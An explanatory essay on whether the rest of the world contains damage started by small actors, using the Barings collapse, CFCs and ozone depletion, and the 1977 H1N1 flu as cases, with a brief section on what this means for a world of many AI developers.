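# When small actors caused global-scale damage, and what that implies for a world with many advanced AIs

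## The claim that the rest of the world limits one actor's damage

Most accidents and crimes harm only the people closest to them, and neighbours, insurers, courts, hospitals and competitors absorb the loss. But a few refrigerant chemicals, imported animals and short pieces of software, each introduced by a handful of people, have done damage across continents. The *containment assumption* is the claim that the rest of the world will keep any one actor's damage from becoming global. It matters most for a *small actor*, meaning a person, team, firm or unit that is tiny compared with the population its action affects. The assumption is old and usually unstated, but it matters more now that several separate companies and governments are building advanced AI.

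### How Barings failed and who absorbed the loss

Barings, a London merchant bank more than two centuries old, failed on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, had lost more money than the bank had. His authorised job was to exploit small price gaps between near-identical contracts on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk because a purchase in one city offsets a sale in the other. He was also secretly selling options on the Nikkei, an index of Japanese shares. This amounted to a bet that Japanese share prices would not move far in either direction (Kuprianov, 1995, *Derivatives Debacles*).

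Leeson hid losses of £2 million in 1992, £21 million in 1993 and £185 million in 1994. After an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, the Nikkei fell by more than 1,500 points in five days, and he tried to win the money back by buying Nikkei futures. By 23 February his holding equalled 49 per cent of all outstanding March contracts. Once the exchanges had closed out his positions, the losses totalled £927 million, against Barings' equity of £440 million.

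Very little of this reached anyone outside the bank, partly because Barings was not very big. In *2020 hindsight*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Dubow (2020) points out that Barings' balance sheet ranked only 32nd among British banks and that turmoil was limited when markets opened on the Monday. The Bank of England had expected this. In its *Report and accounts 1995*, the governor, Edward George, judged the risk of knock-on effects "relatively small". He also explained that Barings was insolvent, so any public money would almost certainly have been lost, whereas a sound bank short of cash could have repaid a loan.

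Other people's reserves absorbed much of the damage. The shareholders, chiefly a charity called the Baring Foundation, took a large part of the loss. ING, a Dutch bank, bought the business for £1 and then had to put in £660 million to restore its capital, and depositors lost nothing. The money Barings had already lodged with the Singapore exchange covered the cost of closing its positions there, though Kuprianov could not establish whether the Osaka exchange lost anything. The Bank of England was ready to lend to the rest of the banking system. On the Monday, Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that "global markets should be quite strong enough to absorb it without lasting damage" (Hansard 1995). He was applying the containment assumption to one bank, and he turned out to be right.

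The authorities also had a little time, because Barings's chairman called the Bank of England on a Friday and the exchanges were shut for the weekend. British banks offered all the capital Barings needed, provided that somebody could cap further losses on Leeson's open contracts. Nobody could, so the rescue failed, but the Bank of England was able to announce the failure before the Far Eastern markets opened. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings might have survived if somebody had found the losses at the end of 1994, after more than two years of concealment. The losses grew from just over £200 million to £827 million over the next two months, and a quarter of the final loss came on a single day.

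### The Tuesday after

Barings's losses came closer to spreading than the quiet Monday suggests. The Singapore exchange, SIMEX, announced that from Tuesday 28 February it would double the margin on its Nikkei futures, which is the deposit traders make against possible losses. Several of its American member firms feared that the exchange would use their deposits to cover Barings's debts, and they threatened not to pay. If they had refused, they would have lost their positions and SIMEX would have faced a series of defaults. According to Kuprianov, many traders already doubted that the exchange's clearing house was solvent. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the American futures regulator, pressed the Monetary Authority of Singapore to promise that members' deposits would not go towards Barings's losses. The Authority made that promise in a short statement before trading began on Tuesday, and the members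 paid.

Three terms are useful here because they also apply to disasters that have nothing to do with banks. A *carrier* is whatever takes harm from its origin to the rest of the world, such as air, trade, debt or a network. At SIMEX the carrier was debt. A *shared dependency* is something that many separate actors rely on, so that its failure hits them together. The clearing house was one, because it stood behind every member's trades. A *firebreak* is a separation that stops damage from passing between parts of a system. The promise from Singapore was a firebreak, improvised in about a day. American law already had a permanent one, which strictly separated a futures firm's own assets from its customers' money. Japanese law had no such rule, and Kuprianov remarks that few people knew this until Barings collapsed.

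Dubow also speculates that Barings' failure might have tipped the markets into panic if it had coincided with other frightening events. Reserves elsewhere protect against one actor's damage only if the same shock, or another one at the same time, has not already drained them. ING had £660 million to spend because it was not in trouble itself that month.

### Triggers and weaknesses

Dubow also rejects the popular story that one man broke the bank. Barings's management had left Leeson to monitor his own trading. When the internal auditors found out, they ordered an end to the arrangement. The Singapore office replied that it had ended, and nobody checked. The Bank of England had waived the limit on how much cash the London bank could send to its securities business in Singapore, and Barings sent £742 million in all.

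A *trigger* is the event that sets off a disaster, as distinct from the weaknesses that let it grow. The Kobe earthquake was a trigger, and the lack of controls was a weakness that had existed for years.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis of 2007–09, relied heavily on this distinction. Many accounts of that crisis begin with losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) observed that the world's stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a day without obvious ill effect. He also compared two much larger losses. The fall of internet shares a few years earlier had wiped out more than $8 trillion of paper wealth and was followed by a short, mild recession, while the fall in American house prices wiped out nearly $7 trillion and came with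 a global panic. Bernanke attributed the difference mainly to who bore the losses. Many kinds of investor had shared the losses on internet stocks, but the mortgage losses were concentrated in a few heavily indebted firms at key points of the financial system.

Two crashes are too few to establish a rule, and Bernanke concedes that much of the fall in house prices came after the worst of the panic and was probably a result of it. But the comparison is enough to show that the size of the first loss is a poor guide to how far the damage will spread, and the size of the actor that caused it is a poor guide for the same reason.

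### What the assumption means for AI

For AI, the containment assumption affects whether it is safer to have many developers or few. *Multipolar AI* means a world in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and none dominates. Under the test in Bales (2025), *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, no single actor could do as it liked against the united opposition of everyone else. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the AI industry may be moving in this direction. If containment holds, such a world has a safeguard, because when one developer blunders, the others still have working systems, money and staff. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a funder of AI research, similarly argues that if a single organisation were in charge of AI, its failure could bring down the whole system, though the essay grants that many holders means many possible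 attackers. Some writers go further with the strategy-stealing argument, which holds that well-meaning holders of AI can copy whatever a harmful one does to gain influence. If containment fails, though, each extra developer is another possible source of a global accident, and the least careful can determine everyone's risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the wide spread of AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The AI company Anthropic used to promise to hold the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise, on the ground that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument treats the risk as a property of the whole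 group of developers, although it is convenient for a company with rivals and concerns a race more than an accident.

### Reproduction and doubling

Leeson's losses grew fast, but only within one firm. Harm that reaches the whole world has often been self-replicating, and the usual measure of this comes from epidemiology. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2021) defines the *reproduction number*, R, as the average number of new infections that one infected person causes. The idea also applies to other things that spread by contact, such as computer infections (new infections per infected computer) and bank failures (new failures per failed bank). An outbreak can grow only if R is above 1. If R is below 1, each round of cases is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out.

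Suppose each case causes two new cases after three days. One case then leads to two new ones on day 3, four on day 6, 1,024 on day 30 and just over a million on day 60. The outbreak is barely visible for most of the first month.

If the authorities cut R from 2 to 0.8 on day 30, the outbreak will eventually die out, but the 1,024 current cases will cause about 819 more, those will cause about 655, and so on, for a total of roughly 4,100 further cases. If the authorities act nine days later, cases will have doubled three more times, so there will be 8,192 current cases and nearly 33,000 to follow, eight times as many as if they had acted on day 30.

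R doesn't measure how fast something spreads. If rounds were three hours apart instead of three days, the same R of 2 would produce the million in two and a half days. Epidemiologists therefore also track the growth rate, or the doubling time that follows from it. *The growth rate of COVID-19*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, treats both R and the growth rate as valid measures and recommends R for judging how strong a countermeasure has to be. At an R of 2, it must prevent more than half of all transmission. How long anyone has to put the countermeasure in place depends on the doubling time.

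In these terms, the failure of Barings had an R well below 1. R might have risen above 1 when SIMEX's members threatened to withhold their margin, since each default would have given the remaining members another reason not to pay.

### Inventing, releasing and spreading

Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, observes that much academic work on global catastrophe has been about how individuals or small groups could cause one by mistake or by malice. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, has argued that the danger may come less from governments than from a few people with advanced technology. Jones thinks this work is valuable but incomplete, because institutions and economic systems shape what individuals can do and how exposed everyone else is. Jones also draws on later researchers who added harms that many people cause together. The standard example is burning fossil fuels, which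 people began doing without knowing the consequences and have continued since learning them.

The correction is a good one, but climate change did not start with a small actor, so it cannot show how small origins and large systems fit together. To see that, it helps to separate three roles that popular accounts merge: the person who invents a thing, the person or firm that releases it, and the many who then spread it. Suppose a new pesticide turns out to be poisonous far from the fields. A chemist makes the compound, a company decides to sell it, and a million farmers spray it. The last farmer may spray it decades after the chemist made it, and no single farmer has a noticeable effect. In other cases, some spreaders make no choice at all, such as a passenger who does not yet feel ill or a computer that passes on malware. Naming only the chemist makes the origin look tiny and the blame simple,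 while looking only at the farmers leaves out the company, which was probably the last party able to prevent the damage by itself.

In the Barings case, exchanges had created the contracts Leeson traded, and his own head office supplied the cash that kept him trading. Hardly anyone outside the firm had a reason to spread the harm further, which was due to luck rather than anyone's precautions.

### Four questions for every case

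We can compare disasters as different as a bank failure and an epidemic by asking the same questions about each. But famous disasters are famous because they spread, so a set of them cannot show how often containment fails.

1. How small was the origin? At Barings it was one trader in a group with about 4,000 employees, helped by managers who did not look.
2. What carried the harm? Barings owed money to exchanges on which many other firms also depended.
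3. How long was it before anyone noticed, and what stopped it? Leeson traded without authority for about two and a half years, and the official inquiry later counted nine warning signs that his managers should have caught. After the discovery, a free weekend, a regulator's intervention and a solvent buyer kept the damage within bounds.
4. What could nobody undo? The shareholders did not get their money back, and Barings never traded as an independent bank again. Its Singapore subsidiary had also been holding about $480 million in margin for 16 American firms. Some large clients waited more than three weeks for their funds, but they did get them. Money is unusually easy to give back. A gas that has mixed into the upper atmosphere, or an animal that has bred across a continent, is a different sort of problem, because there the harm can go on long after the person who started it has stopped.

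## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison people or start a fire. In 1928, after a series of fatal accidents, Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, told the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safer gas. According to Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?*, Midgley and a few colleagues came up with dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon, in three days. It was the first *chlorofluorocarbon*, or CFC, to reach the market. CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had made some in the 1890s but found little use for them.

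*The life and legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr* (Edelmann, 2016) recounts how Midgley demonstrated Freon to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. Freon is indeed neither poisonous nor flammable, and Edelmann thinks it may have saved many lives. But it is harmless in a kitchen because it reacts with almost nothing, which is also why nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down.

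Kinetic Chemicals, which General Motors and DuPont had set up for the purpose, was at first the only firm making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). By 1950, more than 80 per cent of American farms and more than 90 per cent of urban homes had a CFC-cooled refrigerator. After the Second World War, manufacturers also began using CFCs to propel insecticide and hair spray out of cans. Even in the 1970s, roughly twenty companies made nearly all the CFCs produced outside the communist countries.

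### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Ozone is constantly made by sunlight and destroyed by natural reactions, so the amount depends on the balance between the two. CFCs upset that balance in four steps.

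1. A CFC molecule leaks out of a refrigerator or a spray can. Rain does not wash it out, so it drifts about for years until it rises into the stratosphere.
2. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom, which sunlight has split from some other molecule: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

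This turns an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine atom free to start again. It stops when it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which eventually sinks and washes out in rain. By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before that happens. At that rate, a kilogram of CFC-11, a close relative of Freon with three chlorine atoms in each molecule, destroys about 100 tonnes of ozone over the years. Sunlight keeps making more ozone, so the ozone layer gets thinner but doesn't disappear.

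This multiplier is large, but it differs from an epidemic's reproduction number because each round of reactions ends with as many chlorine atoms as it began with. Chlorine in the stratosphere therefore increases only as fast as people add it, and the total starts to fall once they stop. An epidemic can keep spreading after the laboratory where it began is closed, because people who are already infected can infect others.

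The gas does the same damage in the same places wherever people release it. Winds spread a long-lived gas around its own hemisphere within a month or two and into the other within about a year, and CFC-12, Midgley's original Freon, lasts more than a century. That lifetime comes from NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the last complete edition of a survey that scientists prepare for governments every four years.

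The worst damage happened over Antarctica, although people released very little of the chemicals there. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles, stable chlorine compounds turn back into forms that sunlight can split when it returns in spring. Step 4 rarely happens there because free oxygen atoms are scarce. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules can pair up, and sunlight then breaks the pair apart and frees both chlorine atoms. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, attributes the large ozone hole of 2026 mainly to an unusually strong vortex.

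### From a calculation to a treaty

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, studied what would happen to it. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, they argued that CFCs would last for between 40 and 150 years and break down only in the stratosphere, where the chlorine they released would destroy ozone. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. By then, about 45 years after Midgley developed CFCs, world production was approaching a million tonnes a year.

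The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses of CFCs grew and the scientific case against them seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent.

The following year three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, gave the first public warning that the damage had begun. They published measurements from Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast, where a few people had been measuring the ozone overhead since 1957 with an old-fashioned instrument. The October average had dropped from around 300 units to below 200, with most of the drop in about ten years. The staff had not expected to find this, and no model had predicted it. A NASA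 satellite had recorded the same low values, but the processing software had flagged the lowest as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It originally required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, which also received money to help them switch. DuPont, the largest producer, agreed in March 1988 to stop making CFCs.

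The treaty also had to deal with countries that might refuse to join. Non-members could have taken in the factories that members were closing and cancelled out their cuts. The Protocol's trade rules, which some writers on AI governance would like to copy, discouraged this. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and stop selling CFCs to them from 1993. They also had to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to non-members, and in the end every country joined. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because the Antarctic measurements, the money and the arrival of substitutes also encouraged countries to join.

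### Two worlds that did not happen

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated what would have happened if nobody had controlled these chemicals and their use had grown by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed almost to zero because the air there had become cold enough for the kind of ozone-destroying reactions that occur over Antarctica. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled at middle latitudes in the northern summer.

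The simulation assumes that people would have kept buying more CFCs every year even as their crops failed and their skin burned, which seems unlikely. Its figures for 2065 are best read as an estimate of the damage if people had never reacted. But even an abrupt halt in, say, 2030 would have left several decades' worth of CFCs in the air, with no way to remove them.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom, and does not need polar cold to destroy it. He thought that if the chemical industry had built its products on bromine, a catastrophic ozone hole would have covered the whole world in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone had the knowledge or the instruments to find the cause. He concluded that humanity had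 been extremely lucky.

Industry made some bromine compounds, mainly for fire extinguishers, but in small amounts. According to NOAA, chemicals controlled by the treaty accounted for 13.9 parts per trillion of bromine in the lower atmosphere in 2020, compared with 2,560 parts per trillion of chlorine. Nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer. Midgley's team wanted a chemical that would not poison people or catch fire, and bromine compounds can also meet those requirements.

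### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

Few of the people who caused the original ozone hole knew they were doing harm. The clearest case of a small group damaging the ozone layer came after CFC production had been illegal almost everywhere for years.

CFC-11 was a standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster as old foam and equipment ran out of gas to leak. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline at remote measuring stations was steady from 2002 to 2012 and then slowed by about half. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres also widened, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. Changes in stratospheric winds could explain at most half of the apparent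 increase in emissions. The best estimate was an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Old foam could hardly account for that, so someone was probably making new CFC-11.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from two islands downwind of China, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, to estimate that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The source of the rest remains unclear because much of the world had no monitoring station close enough to detect it.

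Exposing the emissions seems to have reduced them. Global emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020, which suggests that most of the unexpected emissions had stopped. NOAA attributes around 60 per cent of the fall to eastern China, with a wide margin of error. The uncertainties are too large to tell whether all of the illicit emissions have ended. About six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, even though governments had banned the gas and scientists were measuring it continuously.

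### How long one year's emissions stay in the air

Nature removes about 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, the Associated Press (2018) reported, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 50 years. That is enough to work out what happens to one year's extra emissions. If M₀ tonnes enter the air, the amount left after t years is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(−t/50)

For the 13,000 tonnes of a single year, this gives:

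| Years later | Share left | Tonnes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13,000 |
| 10 | 82% | 10,600 |
| 35 | 50% | 6,500 |
| 50 | 37% | 4,800 |
| 100 | 14% | 1,800 |

Someone who bought a foam-insulated refrigerator in 2015 will probably throw it away long before half of that year's extra gas has left the air. Six years at the same rate would have put 78,000 tonnes into the air. About 73,500 tonnes would still have been there at the end of the six years, and about 27,000 would remain fifty years after that. These figures leave out the gas still trapped in the new foam, which will leak out over decades.

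The damage would have been limited even if the extra emissions had gone on for ever. By the same arithmetic, the extra CFC-11 in the air would have levelled off at 650,000 tonnes, when the 2 per cent lost each year equalled the 13,000 tonnes added. That is roughly an eighth of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere in the late 2010s. CFC-11 supplies a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere, as Montzka and colleagues note, so the extra emissions would have permanently raised that chlorine by about 3 per cent. A year's delay in stopping them adds only one more year's emissions, whereas delay in stopping a growing epidemic multiplies the harm.

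EFCTC, a trade body for European fluorocarbon producers, argued at the time that even continued emissions at this level would not significantly affect recovery. A trade body has an interest in saying so, but the claim isn't absurd. The 2022 assessment estimates that the unreported production between 2012 and 2019 will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years and global ozone by about one year. Whether that is significant is partly a matter of judgment, but an extra year of slightly stronger ultraviolet light for eight billion people is a remarkably large effect for some foam factories and their suppliers to have.

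### When the ozone layer will recover

Recovery usually means a return to the ozone levels of 1980. NOAA expects this around 2040 for the average over most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked in 1993 and had fallen by only 11.5 per cent by 2020, despite one of the most successful treaties ever made. The full report of NOAA's next *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* is due at the end of 2026.

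Weather hides this trend in any single year. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was among the smallest in decades. At its worst it lacked 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to the United Nations' weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite measurements began in 1979, although the amount of chlorine overhead had barely changed since the year before.

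An exemption in the treaty casts more serious doubt on the dates. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators believed that only about 0.5 per cent of them escaped. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that this assumption no longer holds. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that use of these chemicals grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, recovery there would come around 2066, much later than the 2040 given above for most of the world, so the two studies evidently measure recovery differently, and the length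 of the delay is more useful than the date.

Governments have not closed the monitoring gaps that hid part of the CFC-11 emissions. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new measuring stations in poorly covered regions and measures against illegal trade. They could not agree on either, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Did a small actor really do this?

Midgley's effect on the atmosphere depended on many other people. He died in 1944, before most of the CFCs were released. An industry chose to sell them for ever more purposes, and hundreds of millions of customers bought them. The historian John McNeill, quoted by Edelmann, credited Midgley with a greater effect on the atmosphere than any other creature that has ever lived, but this holds him responsible for every refrigerator and spray can that other people made and bought. Bill Kovarik, a professor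 of communication who has studied Midgley's career, told CNN that Midgley "was just an employee". The historian Gerald Markowitz added that somebody else would have found these products if Midgley had not.

This objection is right about the size of the damage. No laboratory or factory could have made the ozone hole alone, and the closest thing to a test, the illicit CFC-11, delayed recovery by a few years at most. The ozone hole took about half a century of widespread purchases of products made with CFCs, so it doesn't prove that one careless team can wreck the planet.

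Markowitz's point is less reassuring than it sounds, though. If another chemist would soon have found CFCs, the rest of the world would have adopted them just as eagerly, and more caution from Midgley would have made little difference to the ozone layer. Other people were supposed to be the safeguard, but they spread the harm because they had no reason to resist a product that worked well and hurt nobody they could see. Even if the invention was inevitable, the small team had some influence over the outcome, because a bromine-based refrigerant could have spread through the same shops and done far more damage.

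The small number of producers also helped to end the problem. Governments had to stop a few dozen companies from making the gas, rather than persuade every refrigerator owner. Those companies could also earn money from the substitutes. The foam makers in China were harder to deal with because they were small and scattered and had strong reasons to hide.

Leaded petrol, Midgley's other famous product, spread as widely as CFCs, but its damage was mostly local. In 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. People already knew that lead was poisonous. According to Edelmann, five workers died within the first two months at a new plant. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead at a press conference in 1924 to prove it safe, and soon needed treatment for lead poisoning. The industry replied that nobody had proved any harm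 from exhaust fumes, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. Traces of the lead reached Greenland's ice, but most of it fell near traffic, on the streets and soil where children played. A government could therefore protect most of its people by banning leaded petrol, whatever its neighbours did, whereas a country that gave up CFCs would still have lost its ozone if other countries had kept using them.

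## The 1977 influenza and other laboratory-linked outbreaks

A virus copies itself, so unlike CFCs, it can spread after an escape without anyone making or selling more of it. The clearest case is an influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 after apparently being extinct for twenty years. Most scientists who have studied it think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and it is the only pandemic that scientists widely attribute to research.

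Virologists name influenza A viruses after two proteins on their surface, H and N. An H1N1 virus caused the 1918 pandemic, and its descendants kept infecting people until 1957, when H2N2 displaced them. H3N2 replaced H2N2 in 1968. In November 1977 Soviet health officials reported H1N1 in Moscow, and the disease became known as Russian flu. Chinese scientists had isolated the same virus that May, in the port of Tientsin and in the northeastern provinces of Liaoning and Jilin.

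### A virus that had stopped evolving

Influenza viruses make many errors when they copy their genes, so a strain that spreads from person to person for twenty years changes a great deal. Burke (2024), in *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'*, describes how the microbiologist Peter Palese and his colleagues cut up the 1977 virus's genetic material with enzymes and separated the pieces by size and electrical charge. This produced a distinctive pattern of spots, which was essentially the same as the pattern from human strains of about 1950.

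Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, used modern sequence data to repeat the comparison. For the H protein, a chain of 566 amino acids, they found the closest matches in strains from Albany, New York, in 1948 and 1950, from Rome in 1949 and from an army base in Missouri in 1951. They reported four differences between these strains and the 1977 virus, and a match of 98.4 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, since four differences in 566 would be a match of 99.3 per cent, but either match is far too close for the virus to have been circulating in the years between.

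The virus must therefore have spent about 27 years hardly reproducing. Massey (2024), in *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, considers where it could have done so. It is unlikely to have lain dormant in an animal, because there is no direct evidence that influenza can do this, 27 years is a long time for a single host to live, and viruses of this kind usually change quickly when they persist in an animal. Natural ice is a slightly better explanation, since bird influenza seems to survive in frozen water for about a year, but its viability would probably drop over longer periods. A laboratory freezer is a much better explanation, because virologists had been storing old strains in freezers for years. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, called this last possibility "a disturbing thought", because it implied that somebody had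 concealed experiments with live virus.

*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* treats a laboratory leak as a possible explanation for the 1977 outbreak but not the only one, for two reasons. One of the virus's genes resembles a strain from 1947, so the virus may be a mixture of two strains, which can form in nature as well as in a laboratory. Also, a laboratory responsible for the leak would probably have known and said so by now. The first reason is weak, because both parent strains are decades too old and something would still have had to preserve them until 1977. The second is weaker still. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues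 (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

### Laboratory accident, vaccine trial or weapon

The evidence about how the virus got out is much weaker. Burke's account begins at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where a 19-year-old private collapsed and died on a march in February 1976. Doctors found that he had an H1N1 virus from pigs, and tests showed that more than 200 other recruits had caught it. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and laboratories elsewhere started their own H1N1 research. The pig virus never spread beyond the base. Burke thinks that one of these research groups thawed an old human strain, either to make a weakened live vaccine or to test whether vaccinated people could resist infection, and that the strain escaped and caused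 the 1977 pandemic.

The best testimony about the virus's origin is second-hand. Palese wrote in 2004 that the virus was thought to have come from vaccine trials in the Far East, in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. He based this on a conversation with Chi-Ming Chu, China's leading influenza expert. Burke finds both men highly credible but accepts that nobody knows exactly how the virus would have escaped from such a trial.

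Rozo and Gronvall also favour a vaccine trial as the explanation. Almost 40,000 Soviet children took part in eight trials of live influenza vaccines between 1962 and 1973. Many of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait typical of viruses weakened for use in vaccines. Rozo and Gronvall think a biological weapon is unlikely, though they can't rule it out. They also doubt that a single laboratory accident caused the outbreak, because almost identical viruses turned up in three parts of China at nearly the same time.

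That last argument looks weak. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, used the virus's family tree to estimate that it had been circulating for about a year before anyone detected it. After a year of spreading, a virus could surface in three places at once wherever it had begun. The estimate also makes Burke's account harder to support. Burke places the release in or near Tientsin in the spring of 1976, but Wertheim concluded that the undetected year makes the place of origin difficult to determine. A release that spring would also have come only weeks after Ford's announcement, leaving very little time for anyone in China to plan and run a large trial in response. The estimate is approximate, so a release later in 1976 may also fit.

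The official denials don't settle the matter either. In 1978 the World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out a laboratory accident after Soviet and Chinese researchers said that their laboratories had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Those researchers had the most to lose from saying otherwise. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War.

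Rozo and Gronvall found 41 publications that took a position on the origin of the 1977 virus, and the laboratory accident became a more popular explanation as scientists began to argue about *gain-of-function* research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They object that we can learn little about the risks of such research today from a vaccine trial in the 1970s. That is a fair point about gain-of-function research, but it matters less for the containment assumption, because a few researchers would have given a disease to much of the world whether the cause was a freezer accident or a botched trial.

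### Who fell ill

The virus mainly infected people under about 26, because most older people had been exposed to it before 1957 and were still immune. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, 76 per cent of the total, fell ill within nine days in early 1978, and the academy suspended all training.

The illness was usually mild. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below the 6 per 100,000 of ordinary seasonal influenza, while Burke puts it at about a third of the rate for most strains. Rozo and Gronvall's figure comes from American records. Applying it to the world's population at the time, about 4.2 billion, gives roughly 210,000 deaths, but this is only a guess, because American death rates may not reflect those in poorer countries. Published estimates of the worldwide toll vary widely, reaching as high as 700,000.

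No authority stopped the virus, and its descendants kept infecting people until a different H1N1 virus replaced them in the 2009 pandemic. In earlier pandemics the new influenza virus had displaced the old one, but this time H1N1 and H3N2 circulated together. The harm from the release includes three decades of extra seasonal influenza, although some of the people infected would otherwise have caught H3N2.

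The main limit on the damage was the immunity of people over 26, who had been exposed to the same virus a generation earlier. This protection was unplanned. If the virus had been new to everyone alive, the whole population would have been susceptible.

### Outbreaks that ended

Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 killed at least one person, but only the 1977 influenza is known to have spread worldwide. Some of the others had almost no chance of doing so, because anthrax and brucellosis, a livestock disease, do not normally pass from person to person. When a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, leaked brucellosis bacteria in 2019, more than 10,000 people tested positive, but the outbreak resembled a chemical leak more than an epidemic.

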